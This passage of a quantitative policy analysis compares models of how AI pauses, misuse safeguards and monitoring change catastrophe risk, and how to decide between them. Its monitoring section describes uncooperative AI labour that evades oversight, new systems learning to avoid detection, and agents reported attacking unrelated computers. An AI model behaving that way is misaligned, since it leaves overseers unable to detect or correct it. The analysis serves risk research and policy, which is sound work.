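| B | Steps | Useless | 75 percent | 75 percent | 0 |
| C | Time | Useless | 75 percent | 90 percent | +15 |

With equal weights, the average effect is −7 points and the spread is 51 points, about seven times as large. If an analyst reserves 10 percent probability for models outside the set, the earlier formula, with limits of −75 and +25 points, puts the expected effect between about −40 and +16 points. The models inside the set already give effects of opposite sign, so the probability reserved for outside models is not the main obstacle to determining the sign.

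The 75 percent figure is the AI Futures Project's judgement, offered "for the sake of example". The project said it was highly uncertain about how fast takeoff would be and how hard alignment is. Gan cites much lower estimates from others, including 25 percent from a group of forecasters for an AI takeover by 2100 and medians of 5 to 10 percent in surveys of AI researchers.

If the risk at full speed were 10 percent instead of 75 percent, the three effects would be about −6, 0 and +6 percentage points, and their average would be almost exactly zero. Model A lowers the cumulative hazard by about as much as model C raises it, but the average effect is −7 points at a starting risk of 75 percent because that risk has much more room to fall than to rise.

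Gan derived the factor of 0.36 from an example by the AI Futures Project, so it is not a measurement either. In the example, outside assessors estimate each company's risk, the government caps it, and the overall risk falls from 75 to about 40 percent. Gan treated that scheme as a 12-month pause and calculated that each month of safety research would have to remove 8.3 percent of all later hazard to give the same result. Model A's 39 percent is therefore little more than a restatement of the project's 40 percent, and citing it as evidence that a pause works would be circular.

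The table omits the case in which danger builds up with time and research works. Gan gives a test for such cases. Let m be the rate at which a month of research reduces later hazard, A the cumulative hazard still to come, and w the monthly hazard during a pause. If development afterwards follows the same course as before, a pause lowers the risk when mA is greater than w. With model C's hazard, w / A is 0.077 / 1.386, so research would have to remove more than about 5.4 percent of later hazard each month for the pause to lower the risk. At the fitted 8.3 percent, the pause lowers the risk from 75 to 66 percent, even though all the danger comes from exposure.

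Model C also depends on the assumption that the danger ends with the takeoff period, as it does in Gan's main scenario. This might happen because very capable AI that is still under control can help make its successors safe. If the constant hazard continued for decades, a pause would add no exposure by any fixed date, so its effect would be zero.

### Promising a ceiling and a deadline

In Gan's own scenario, half the danger is state hazard and half is step hazard, and three quarters of the total comes in the last three months of an 18-month takeoff. The first systems have a state hazard of only 0.0024 a month, about a thirtieth of model C's, so waiting at the start adds very little danger. Slowing development therefore has nearly the same benefit in this scenario as in model A, even though half of the danger builds up with time.

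The paper examines whether a regulator could guarantee both that the combined monthly hazard from three companies stays at or below 0.049 and that no level of capability arrives more than 12 months late. A rival would need 12 months to catch up. Whether the regulator can meet both limits depends on how productive safety research is, which the regulator doesn't know.

Without any safety knowledge, the final system's state hazard would be 2.82 a month, or 57 times the ceiling, so safety research must halve it 5.8 times. With every chip devoted to safety, one halving takes 2.9 months at the fitted productivity, and all 5.8 take 17.2 months. The deadline leaves 18 + 12 = 30 months. If productivity is below 57 percent (17.2 / 30) of the fitted value, no policy can meet both the ceiling and the deadline.

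That calculation leaves no computing power for developing anything, so its result is a minimum. Gan also finds a policy that works whenever productivity is at least 69 percent of the fitted value. Under this policy, the developer does only safety research for 12 months, then follows the full-speed path a year late. Because computing power quadruples in that year, the developer needs only an eighth of it for capability research instead of half, and puts the rest into safety. Whether any policy works between 57 and 69 percent remains open.

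At 69 percent, this policy leaves an 8 percent risk of catastrophe, against 75 percent at full speed. However, the 75 percent figure assumes the fitted productivity, while the 8 percent figure assumes a lower one. Less productive research would also make full-speed development more dangerous, raising its risk to 93.5 percent at half the fitted productivity. Comparing the two paths at the same productivity would therefore give a reduction larger than 67 points.

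Customers get no AI services until month 30, so they lose all of the services' value over the first two years and 13 percent of it over five years. If the regulator could be sure that productivity was at least the fitted value, a version with 7.5 months of learning would also leave an 8 percent risk, but customers would lose 4.1 percent of the value over five years. These figures include only lost services and don't account for the chance that customers would not survive to use them.

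The policy works only if lessons from early systems still apply to later ones. If half of safety knowledge goes out of date over the takeoff period, the policy needs 107 percent of the fitted productivity instead of 69 percent.

A ceiling can raise the risk when research productivity is low. At a quarter of the fitted productivity, with the full-speed risk still set at 75 percent, staying under the ceiling delays development by 52 months. The exposure during those extra months raises the total risk by 20 percentage points.

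### Speed, timing and spare chips

Other models in this literature differ mainly in how danger depends on time, progress and speed. Gan takes the distinction between time and progress from *Existential Risk and Growth*, a working paper by Philip Trammell and Leopold Aschenbrenner. If danger builds up with time, slowing down raises the risk unless it also improves safety. If danger comes from progress alone, speed makes no difference. But if the monthly danger from progress rises more than in proportion to speed, slowing down lowers the risk. For example, if the monthly step hazard rose with the square of the speed, going half as fast would halve the total hazard.

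The same assumption determines how chips that accumulate during a pause affect the risk. In the scenario, a year's pause at the start delays the end of the takeoff by only about five months, because the developer restarts with four times the computing power. The developer then passes through the most dangerous levels faster than it would have without a pause. Even if safety research is useless, the pause lowers the risk by 4.7 points, because waiting adds 0.03 to the cumulative hazard and the faster passage subtracts 0.20. A pause that starts after month 12.8 raises the risk, because waiting is much more dangerous by then.

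That benefit assumes that faster progress doesn't make each step more dangerous. If it does, the rush after a pause could be worse than steady progress. The AI Futures Project worries that a long international agreement could leave so many unused chips that takeoff would be very fast once the agreement ended.

A 2026 paper by the philosopher Nick Bostrom on the timing of superintelligence weighs safety gained against exposure, much as the test above does, so the effect it estimates can be positive or negative. As Gan describes it, a later pause can be worth more in Bostrom's model because stronger systems may make safety research more productive. In Gan's scenario, starting the pause at once is still best even if research becomes three times as productive over the takeoff period. If half of early knowledge also goes out of date, the best start moves to month 9.2, and the pause lowers the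 risk by 48 points instead of 45.

The paper also compares several rules under ten versions of safety research. The versions differ in how productive the research is, how well its knowledge carries over, whether it also speeds up capabilities, and whether danger continues after the takeoff. In each version, the risk at full speed is 75 percent. The table gives the change in that risk in percentage points, and the average weights all ten versions equally.

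| Rule | Largest reduction | Worst result | Average | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum shares of computing power for customers and safety | −70.9 | −15.3 | −54.1 | 55.6 |
| Pause, with research chips moved to safety | −67.8 | −20.8 | −50.0 | 47.0 |
| Pause, with all chips serving customers | −16.7 | −6.4 | −11.8 | 10.3 |
| Ceiling on monthly risk | −73.7 | +24.5 | −21.0 | 98.2 |
| Only older models may assist AI research | −36.0 | +12.1 | −11.2 | 48.1 |

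Both kinds of pause lower the risk in all ten versions, while the ceiling's results range from the best in the table to the worst. The agreement about pauses is weaker evidence than it seems, because all ten versions use the same hazard equation, start each pause on its best possible date, and give research at least a quarter of its fitted productivity. None of them covers the case in Models B and C, where research has no effect.

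### Adding a rival

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) adds a second country that is six months behind and keeps racing. Either country's AI can cause the catastrophe. The follower needs 12 months to catch up with a leader that stops, because 81 percent of its progress at first comes from the leader's discoveries, which run out as the gap closes.

The results depend heavily on what happens when one country finishes first. In the first column of figures below, its AI can end the danger from the other country's AI, for example by defensive action. In the second, each country's development remains dangerous until it is complete.

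| Policy | Global risk if the first to finish ends the danger | Global risk if both run to completion |
|---|---|---|
| Both race | 80 percent | 99 percent |
| Leader pauses for 12 months and does safety research | 29 percent | 94 percent |
| Leader obeys a ceiling on monthly risk | 97 percent | 99 percent |
| Leader uses only older models for AI research | 87 percent | 97 percent |
| Both pause for 24 months and do safety research | 7 percent | 79 percent |

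A pause by the leader lowers global risk by 51 points under the first assumption and by 5 under the second. Gan states that the first is an assumption, not a result. Without that assumption, most of the risk comes from a follower whose safety research is half as productive as the leader's, and a pause in the leading country does little to reduce that risk.

A rival can also reverse the sign of a measure's effect. The ceiling lowers the leader's own risk from 75 to 65 percent if the follower is ignored, but raises global risk from 80 to 97 percent if the follower races. The ceiling slows the leader late, when its systems are most dangerous, and the follower catches up during the delay, leaving two very dangerous programmes running at the same time.

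A joint pause of 12 months leaves a risk of 27 percent, only slightly below the 29 percent when only the leader pauses. The main advantage of an agreement is that it can last longer, but it becomes harder to keep as chips accumulate. If the follower secretly broke the agreement on the first day, it would need 12 months to catch up. After two years of compliance, it would need only 5.7 months, so the leader would have much less time to notice and respond.

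Gan estimates that both countries would be willing to comply, and to pay for enough monitoring, until month 18.9 of a 36-month pause. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this to month 31.8, and doubling it rules out an agreement from the start. These dates depend on invented values for survival, national power and the cost of inspections, so they indicate whether each factor would lengthen or shorten an agreement, but not how long a real treaty would last.

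Some models of racing treat the rival's behaviour as a choice. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?*, an opinion article, describes one from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute. Depending on the size of the winner's advantage, the harm from losing control and two other factors, both players pause, both race, both would like to pause but distrust each other, or the leader pauses while the laggard sprints. In that last case, the article reports, the laggard stops sprinting when it comes to fear catastrophe more, not when it gets fewer chips. The model describes the players' behaviour but does not quantify the risk. If the model is right, a pause helps most where the rival also wants one, and may otherwise just hand over the lead.

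### The dispute over pacing

The case for pacing depends mainly on the claim that safety research is productive now. The Indian Express quotes Amodei calling current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" into how to build AI well. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that the risk depends on what developers and governments do, and rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster. In the equation, he thinks effort raises S substantially, which would make models B and C both wrong.

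Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei mostly asserts, rather than argues, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. The complaint bears on the assumption that separates model A from model B. A field can produce many interesting findings without any of them making the next system much safer.

The AI Futures Project argues that most of the slowdown should come late, when haste is most dangerous and AI systems are capable enough to help with alignment. It therefore prefers a good system of risk limits to fixed shares of computing power, which gain most of their extra time while capability is low. In Gan's main scenario, however, fixed shares lower the risk by 59 points and a ceiling on risk lowers it by 10. The ceiling does slightly better if the productivity of safety research triples as AI systems improve. The simulated ceiling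 is also cruder than the project's proposal, which would reward companies for withdrawing a misbehaving system or choosing a safer design.

The project also argues that a slowdown at home would give China less to copy and allow more time to protect AI models from theft, so it might shrink the lead only slightly. The 81 percent in Gan's model is consistent with this argument but isn't independent support for it, because it comes from the project's own estimates of China's lag and catch-up time. A simpler version of the calculation gives results from 94 down to 58 percent across the project's range of four to eight months for the lag.

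Sceptics reply that a pause would not hold. The New Indian Express points out that the 1963 treaty banning nuclear tests left out underground tests, which other countries could not detect from a distance. From outside, a data centre where a model is training its successor looks the same as one where a model is answering users' questions. This objection is much stronger for a foreign rival that refuses inspectors than for domestic companies, where Amodei wants outside evaluators to work inside each company.

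Political events so far give the sceptics some support. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected the slowdown and that the Chinese newspaper Global Times called it an attempt to hold back China's AI development. If neither government wants to pause, the relevant rows of the table are those in which the follower keeps racing, and the leader may not pause either.

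Both sides often assume that falling behind would be disastrous. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but asks how a small lead in AI models would turn into military domination. If it wouldn't, the 12-month deadline is stricter than necessary, and a longer pause becomes possible. Gan's model also suggests that falling behind need not be disastrous. If the follower secretly advances while the leader waits out a full 36-month pause, the follower overtakes the leader for a time, but the leader still finishes first because its research is faster.

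### Measurements that would separate the models

Models A and B differ in the productivity of safety research. To measure it, researchers could freeze an AI system, give a team six months to make it safer, and count how often it misbehaves in tests the team has never seen. If misbehaviour tracks the hazard, it should fall by about 40 percent at the fitted rate of 8.3 percent a month, whereas model B predicts no change. The team could then apply the same methods to the next, more capable system to see how much of the gain carries over. Misbehaviour in tests is only a stand-in for catastrophe risk, and the result could look better than it is if the system recognises that it is being tested.

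Incident records could help distinguish models B and C. If danger comes from steps, serious incidents should cluster around the training and first use of new systems. If it comes from time, they should continue at a steady rate for as long as a system is in use, after adjusting for its number of users. Some cases will be hard to classify. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked computers unrelated to their task during the company's own development process, and analysts could attribute this either to the step to a new system or to the running of existing agents.

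A rival's progress after the leader slowed down would show how much it relies on the leader. A rival that mostly copies should slow within months, whereas one that depends on its own research would keep advancing. A delay at only one company is a poor test because the rival can still copy the others. Comparing incident records from fast and slow periods of progress could also show whether haste makes each step more dangerous, which determines whether spare chips make a pause better or worse.

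Inspections would show whether a pause was taking place. IFP, an American think tank, recommends that the United States use its AI dialogue with China to prepare ways to verify restraint. Verification would also give forecasters their first data on how much a rule changes behaviour.

Research productivity is probably the best place to start. If a month of safety research reliably removes more than 5.4 percent of later hazard, and the knowledge carries over, the pause would lower the risk whether the danger came from steps or from a constant hazard over time. The sign of its effect would then no longer depend on the choice between those two structures, though it would still depend on what rivals did.

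## Estimating the effect of safeguards and monitoring

A safeguard is meant to limit the harm people can do with the AI systems they already have, whereas a pause changes when more dangerous systems arrive. For example, a developer might train a model to refuse requests for help with hacking. Side effects aside, such a safeguard can't prevent more harm than the AI adds. To forecast its effect, an analyst has to estimate how much harm attackers would do without AI, how much they would do with it, and how much of the difference the safeguard would remove.

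### Splitting an attack into steps

Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, describe how to make these estimates. Most of them work at SaferAI, an organisation that studies the management of AI risks. They start with a specific scenario, defined by the type of attacker, the target and the method of attack. The expected harm in a year is then

attackers × attempts per attacker × chance that an attempt succeeds × damage per success

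Analysts split the chance that an attack succeeds into steps, such as getting into a computer network and then running malicious code there. They first estimate each number without AI, relying heavily on past incidents. Experts then estimate how it would change if the attackers had an AI model that could solve test problems of a given difficulty. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), the companion paper, applies the method in nine models of cyberattacks.

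To estimate a safeguard's effect, the analyst changes the inputs it would affect and recalculates the harm. In an invented case, 50 criminal groups each make 20 attempts a year at an attack with three steps, which succeed with probabilities of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.1. Each attempt has a 2 percent chance of success, so 20 of the 1,000 attempts succeed. AI then raises the first probability to 0.6, and the number of groups rises to 75, so 45 of 1,500 attempts succeed. A safeguard that blocks AI's help with the first step returns that probability to 0.4, so 30 of the 1,500 attempts succeed and the safeguard prevents 15 attacks.

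But the extra 25 groups may have joined because the chance of success had improved. If they give up once it falls, only 20 attacks succeed and the safeguard prevents 25. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that their cyber models leave out this link between the chance of success and the number of attackers.

A safeguard's effect also depends on how the steps of an attack combine. Suppose an attacker has two techniques, each with a 40 percent chance of working, and a safeguard halves the chance for one of them.

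| Use of the two techniques | Success without safeguard | Success with safeguard | Relative fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both must work | 16 percent | 8 percent | 50 percent |
| Either is enough, and the attacker tries both | 64 percent | 52 percent | 19 percent |
| The attacker can try only one, and picks the better | 40 percent | 40 percent | None |

Murray and colleagues' method can represent all of these arrangements. Choosing the wrong one could make a useless safeguard appear to halve the risk.

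### Steps that share a cause

Multiplying average probabilities gives the wrong result when the steps are linked, as they may be in Carlsmith's model. Suppose half of all attackers are skilled and pass each of three steps 80 percent of the time, while the other half pass each step 20 percent of the time. The average for each step is 50 percent, so multiplying the averages gives a 12.5 percent chance of success. The true rate is 26 percent, and skilled attackers account for nearly all of it.

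The error in the estimated effect of a safeguard can be much larger. Suppose a safeguard halves unskilled attackers' chance of passing the first step, but skilled attackers get around it. The average for that step falls from 50 to 45 percent, so the multiplied estimate falls by a tenth. The true success rate falls by less than a hundredth, from 26 to 25.8 percent, because unskilled attackers hardly ever succeeded even without the safeguard.

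Murray and colleagues reduce this problem by asking for the chance of each step given that the earlier ones succeeded. In the example, those chances are about 50, 68 and 76 percent, which correctly multiply to 26 percent. An analyst who then lowers the first figure to 45 percent and leaves the others alone will again predict that the overall chance falls by a tenth. But the later figures should rise, because the safeguard has weeded out unskilled attackers and those who reach the later steps are more skilled than before. The method allows the analyst to solve this by making skill a shared cause of all three steps. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) complain in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* that published AI risk estimates tend to overlook such dependence.

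An expert's answers can be linked in the same way, so Murray and colleagues use one expert's complete set of answers at a time, unlike the modeller who varied the numbers in Carlsmith's model.

In a test of the review process, a cybersecurity expert received twelve probabilities, three of them secretly falsified, and objected to all three. This suggests that reviewers can spot a number that is badly off. It is less clear that they would notice a missing route to the same harm, and the simplified models give such routes a probability of zero.

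### Experts as models

Analysts have few past attacks with biological weapons to learn from, so they rely more on judgement. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* (2025) surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters, who have a record of accurate forecasts. They estimated the risk of a human-caused epidemic in 2028 that kills more than 100,000 people, then estimated it again under various assumptions about AI. The table shows the median expert's answers.

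| Assumption | Annual risk |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3 percent |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a test of solving laboratory problems | 1.5 percent |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25 percent |
| The same, with safeguards and screening | 0.4 percent |

The last row covers a scenario in which AI companies protect their models against jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting a model to ignore its restrictions, and the law requires companies that sell synthetic genetic material to check their customers and orders. Together these measures lower the median by 0.85 percentage points, or 68 percent. This estimate does not isolate the effect of the AI safeguards.

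Each expert is in effect an unwritten model, so an analyst should calculate the effect for each expert before combining the results. The fall of 0.85 percentage points is instead the difference between two group medians, which may come from different experts. Suppose three experts put the risk at 0.5, 1.25 and 6 percent without the measures, and at 0.4, 1.2 and 0.3 percent with them. The median falls from 1.25 to 0.4 percent, as in the survey. But the experts' reductions are 0.1, 0.05 and 5.7 points, so the median reduction is 0.1 points and the average is 1.95. The institute's summary reports group medians, which could arise whether or not the median reduction was close to 0.85 points.

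The survey also asked for the risk "conditional on" a law. This can differ from the risk if someone imposed the law, because an expert might take the law's existence as a sign that worrying incidents had prompted it.

Forecasters disagreed widely in a later survey by the institute. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists for the probability of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 that leads to at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. The median was again 0.3 percent, but a quarter of the forecasters gave 0.005 percent or less and a quarter gave 1 percent or more. If a forecaster at 0.005 percent and another at 1 percent both expected safeguards to cut the risk by 68 percent, they would predict reductions of 0.0034 and 0.68 percentage points, a 200-fold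 difference.

An expected effect depends on the average forecast. The quartiles imply an average risk of at least 0.33 percent but set no useful upper limit. If the quarter of forecasters with the highest estimates gave 5 percent on average, the overall average would be above 1.3 percent, more than four times the median.

The two surveys also provide a rough check on hypothetical answers. Most participants in the 2025 study thought AI would not match the virologists until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025. If the experts' 1.5 percent was right, later forecasts should have risen towards it. The second survey took place after that result and asked about more kinds of outbreak, yet its median was 0.3 percent. Different people answered, so the surveys don't strictly conflict. Still, people may overestimate how much an event will change their minds, and the forecast of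 what safeguards would achieve rests on the same kind of hypothetical answer.

### A trial with laboratory novices

The second survey accompanied an experiment that measured one link in the chain. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 76 to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet and leading AI models with their safety filters off. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants worked without human guidance on five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence.

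Four people in the AI group (5.2 percent) completed the three core tasks, compared with five in the internet group (6.6 percent). Because these counts are so small, the ratio of 0.79 has a wide 95 percent interval, from 0.24 to 2.62. Forecasters had expected AI to help much more. Parry and colleagues report median predictions of 27 percent for the AI group and 12 percent for the internet group.

Hong and colleagues also combined all five tasks in a statistical model, which they chose after seeing the results. They estimated that AI multiplies the chance of success on a typical task by 1.42, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62 and an 85.5 percent probability that the true figure is above 1. (The two intervals end at the same number by coincidence.) The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 stages the researchers tracked, which again suggests a modest benefit. But the best estimate from the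 same experiment shifts from slight harm to moderate help depending on the method of analysis.

Suppose a perfect safeguard had withheld AI's help, so that everyone performed like the internet group. If AI multiplies novices' success by 1.42, the safeguard would have cut their success by 30 percent. If the multiplier is 2.62, the cut would have been 62 percent. If it is 0.74, AI was hindering novices, and the safeguard would have raised their success by 35 percent. This is possible, since the models often gave wrong answers in one of the tasks and both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful source. The trial was large and randomised, but it leaves open whether there was any harm for the safeguard to prevent.

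The upper end of the interval is more useful because it suggests that blocking the AI models of mid-2025 could have prevented at most about three fifths of such novices' successes. This limit may not hold for newer models or for people with more training. In a computer-based study by Scale Labs and several partners, novices with AI consistently outperformed novices with only the internet, and on several tests they outperformed trained experts. An analyst who used that result instead of the laboratory result in a risk model would estimate a much larger effect for the same safeguard.

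The trial's result also needs care when used in a stepwise model. Applying a factor of 1.42 to each of three steps gives a combined factor of 2.9, but when Hong and colleagues used their model to estimate completion of all three core tasks directly, the factor was only 1.32.

Even an exact measure of novices' success would not be enough to determine how much the risk of an epidemic changes. After Parry and colleagues told 65 of the forecasters the results, 26 lowered their own earlier forecasts of that risk, 30 left them unchanged and 9 raised them. The forecasters therefore disagreed even about whether the same evidence should raise or lower the estimated risk. The range of forecasts also narrowed, but participants had seen one another's predictions by then, so their agreement is not independent evidence.

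The forecasters also considered a future trial. Their median risk estimate was 0.3 percent if 5 percent of the AI group succeeded, 0.7 percent if 25 percent did, and 1.3 percent if 50 percent did. These estimates lie close to a straight line that starts at 0.2 percent when no novice succeeds. If that line is right, most of the 0.3 percent comes from sources that a safeguard against novices can't affect, such as the laboratory accidents that the question included.

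### Monitoring AI that builds AI

Murray and colleagues note that analysts have no AI-free baseline when the danger is loss of control over AI. Analysts can instead simulate how a danger inside AI development might grow and how oversight might contain it. In 2026 EleutherAI, an AI research group, published a model that does this.

The model covers the AI labour used to build new AI. Cooperative labour supports human oversight and tends to produce successors that do the same. Uncooperative labour makes successors harder to oversee or correct. "Leakage" is the share of cooperative effort that accidentally produces uncooperative AI. Monitoring detects some misbehaviour, and developers fix what it detects. Monitoring becomes harder as AI work grows more complex and uncooperative systems try to evade it.

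In the central case, 5 percent of the AI labour is uncooperative at the start, monitoring covers half of it, and leakage is 6.2 percent. The uncooperative share eventually settles at about 25 percent. At that point, of every 100 units of AI labour, the 75 cooperative units leak about 5 and the 25 uncooperative units reproduce themselves. That would make about 30 new uncooperative units, but repairs catch 19 percent of them and leave 24. Repairs also destroy some of the work they catch, so total output is 96 units and the uncooperative share stays at a quarter.

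EleutherAI treats any uncooperative share of labour above 10 percent as high risk, though it calls this threshold somewhat arbitrary. Either about three times more monitoring or about six times faster repair would bring the central case below the threshold. Both changes work by roughly doubling the share of uncooperative labour that repairs catch, from 19 to 39 percent. But developers can repair only what they have detected, so even extremely fast repair leaves the uncooperative share at about 8 percent.

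The benefit of extra monitoring depends heavily on leakage, for which EleutherAI has only indirect evidence. The next table is calculated from the model's equations, with all other numbers at their central values.

| Leakage | Uncooperative share with central monitoring | With three times more monitoring | Effect in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.1 percent (half the central value) | Just under 10 percent | 5 percent | About −5 |
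| 6.2 percent | 25 percent | 10 percent | About −15 |
| 12.4 percent (double) | 100 percent | 23 percent | About −77 |

Monitoring helps in every row, but the spread of 72 points is more than twice the mean effect of 32. Only in the central case does it move the outcome from one side of the 10 percent line to the other. (EleutherAI warns that the model is less informative above that line, so 100 percent is best read as a loss of control.)

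EleutherAI also ran the model many times with input values drawn from wide ranges. The uncooperative share ended below 10 percent in 35 percent of these runs. This result depends strongly on how the researchers drew the leakage values. About 37 percent of their draws have leakage below 3 percent, the level that keeps the central case safe. They spread most of the draws evenly on a logarithmic scale, which favours small values. Spreading the same draws evenly on an ordinary scale would put only about 9 percent of them below that level. The 35 percent is also only a baseline, so it does not show the effect of extra monitoring.

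### Good and bad paths with the same record

An obvious way to use monitoring is to track the rate of observed misbehaviour and act if it rises. EleutherAI checked how well this would work when AI contributes as much to AI development as people do. The chance of a good outcome rises from 35 to 60 percent if observed misbehaviour is then no higher than today, and falls to 29 percent if it is higher. When AI contributes five times as much as people, the chance is 79 percent if observed misbehaviour is no higher than today and 22 percent if it is higher.

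These readings are informative, but a clean record can't establish safety. For every good path in the sample, there is a bad path whose observed misbehaviour stays within two percentage points of the good path's indefinitely. Such pairs are nearly observationally equivalent, like the models described earlier, except that the bad path may be one on which only a strong intervention would help.

EleutherAI compares two such worlds, both calibrated to an observed misbehaviour rate of about 2.5 percent. In one, leakage stays at 47 percent. Nearly 40 percent of AI labour is already uncooperative, but monitoring detects only about 7 percent of it. In the other, which follows the AI 2027 scenario, leakage jumps to 90 percent when a new system arrives. Uncooperative labour dominates in both worlds by the time AI contributes a hundred times as much as people.

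The sudden jump raises observed misbehaviour because new uncooperative systems need time to learn to avoid detection. If monitoring detects 10 percent of misbehaviour and the true rate jumps from 5 to 50 percent, the observed rate at first rises from 0.5 to 5 percent. There is no such rise in the world with constant leakage. A plan to halt development when observed misbehaviour doubles could therefore have a large effect in one world and none in the other, although today's record is the same in both. EleutherAI considers the constant-leakage example implausible because it thinks monitoring detects at least 30 percent of misbehaviour, but that estimate also rests on indirect evidence.

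Better audits of old systems could help to distinguish the constant-leakage world from the central case. If researchers keep today's AI models and test them with each new generation of audits, the rate of misbehaviour they find should rise and then level off near the true rate, which would be near 40 percent in the constant-leakage world and near 5 percent in the central case. The answer would arrive late, perhaps after developers had built several more generations of models.

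EleutherAI found support for only one prediction, the first part of this pattern. Anthropic's published reports on its models give scores for misaligned behaviour from a series of audits, and a given model's score tended to rise when Anthropic audited it again with newer tools. EleutherAI had to read the scores off bar charts. The AI models that did the scoring also changed along with the tools, so stricter marking could explain part of the increase. Almost any causal model in which audits improve would also predict this result. The increase supports the idea that older audits missed some misbehaviour, but provides little evidence about leakage or the effect of more monitoring.

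The researchers acknowledge other weaknesses. They treat all observed misbehaviour as if it could spread to later systems, which they say is not true today. If only a tenth of it could, the uncooperative share would settle at around 1.5 percent and extra monitoring would have little left to prevent. By contrast, letting leakage and the spread of misbehaviour fluctuate over time lowers the proportion of good outcomes from 35 percent to between 20 and 29 percent. The model also omits policy changes after a warning and safeguards that limit the damage from misbehaviour without detecting it.

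### Harms outside the scenarios

These estimates cover only harms that somebody thought to describe. Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) argue in *Dark Speculation* that nobody has yet imagined many of the harms AI could cause, so analysts can't assign them probabilities. They propose that separate teams write detailed scenarios and that insurers then estimate the likelihood and cost of each. American insurers already estimate their losses from imagined terrorist attacks. More scenarios would make a risk model more complete, but it would still omit any unlisted harms that safeguards prevent or cause.

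The models also leave out most ways in which a safeguard could make things worse. Analysts using the stepwise method normally represent a safeguard as a lower chance of success at some step. In EleutherAI's model, repairs never fall on cooperative systems by mistake, so more monitoring cannot do harm, which is partly why it helps in all three rows of the table. The laboratory trial did not rule out harm by assumption, and its interval includes the possibility that blocking AI would have helped the novices succeed.

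## Deciding when the models disagree

People can often decide well without knowing how large an effect is. If one forecaster gives a 30 percent chance of rain and another gives 80 percent, a walker who takes an umbrella whenever the chance is above 20 percent will take one either way. The disagreement matters only to someone whose threshold lies between the two forecasts.

In the three simple models described earlier, a 12-month pause in AI development changes a 75 percent risk of catastrophe by −36, 0 or +15 percentage points. Suppose a government considering the pause regards the lost services and delayed discoveries as equivalent to 5 points of risk. The pause is then worthwhile only in model A, the one model in which safety research works. The decision therefore depends on how the government chooses between options when it doesn't know which model is right.

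### Three rules, two answers

The table gives each option's total loss, which is the risk plus the cost. It also gives the regret, which is how much larger that loss is than the best option's loss under the same model.

| | Model A | Model B | Model C | Average | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss with pause | 39 + 5 = 44 | 75 + 5 = 80 | 90 + 5 = 95 | 73 | 95 |
| Loss without pause | 75 | 75 | 75 | 75 | 75 |
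| Regret from pausing | 0 | 80 − 75 = 5 | 95 − 75 = 20 | 8.3 | 20 |
| Regret from not pausing | 75 − 44 = 31 | 0 | 0 | 10.3 | 31 |

A government that gives the models equal weight should pause, because the average loss is 73 with the pause and 75 without it. Choosing by average loss assumes that the weights express what the government believes. If it gives model A a weight of p and splits the rest evenly between the other two, the pause changes the average loss by −36p + 15(1 − p)/2 + 5 = 12.5 − 43.5p. Pausing therefore lowers the average loss when p is above 12.5 / 43.5, or about 29 percent. Equal weights put p at about 33 percent, so they only just favour pausing.

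A government that guards against the worst outcome should not pause, because the worst loss is 95 with the pause and 75 without it. This rule, known as maximin, needs no weights, but it treats a model the government doubts the same as one it firmly believes. It also ignores the size of the benefit in model A. Under it, the government would still not pause even if pausing removed all the risk in that model.

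The result doesn't depend on model C. Without it, the worst loss from pausing is 80, which is still more than 75. When all the models share the same baseline, maximin rejects a costly measure if it has no effect in even one of them. Different baselines can reverse this. If the baseline were 75 percent in model A but only 20 percent in the other two, the losses from pausing would be 44, 25 and about 36. The worst loss would then be 44 with the pause and 75 without it, so maximin would favour pausing.

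The minimax regret rule is to choose the option whose worst regret is smallest. Here that option is pausing, which has a worst regret of 20, compared with 31 for not pausing. Like maximin, the rule needs no weights. It rests on the assumption that what matters is the gap between the chosen option and the best one available, so the answer can depend on which options are on the list. Suppose a third measure lowered the risk to 50 percent under model C, did nothing under the other models and added 10 points to the loss under every model. Its loss under model C would be 60, so the worst regret would rise to 35 for pausing and stay at 31 for not pausing. Adding the third measure would therefore change the choice from pausing to not pausing, even though the measure itself would not be chosen, because its worst regret would be 41.

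*Structural models for policy-making* (Eisenhauer, Gabler and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which the rules disagree in the same way. The results of two policies depend on one uncertain number, and the policies do equally well at its best estimate. Across the plausible range of that number, the first policy gives from 5.8 to 68.7, where more is better, and the second gives from 23.8 down to 16.4. Maximin favours the second policy because its worst result is better. Minimax regret favours the first, because it does at most 18 worse than the second, while the second could do 52 worse than the first. Giving every value in the range equal weight also favours the first. An analyst who uses only the best estimate, which the paper describes as the usual practice in its part of economics, would see no difference between the policies.

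### What it would be worth to know

Before committing itself, a government could try to find out which model is right. The expected value of perfect information is the most that this knowledge could improve the average result. If Lₐₖ is the loss from action a under model k, and wₖ is the model's weight, then

value of perfect information = minₐ Σₖ wₖLₐₖ − Σₖ wₖ minₐ Lₐₖ

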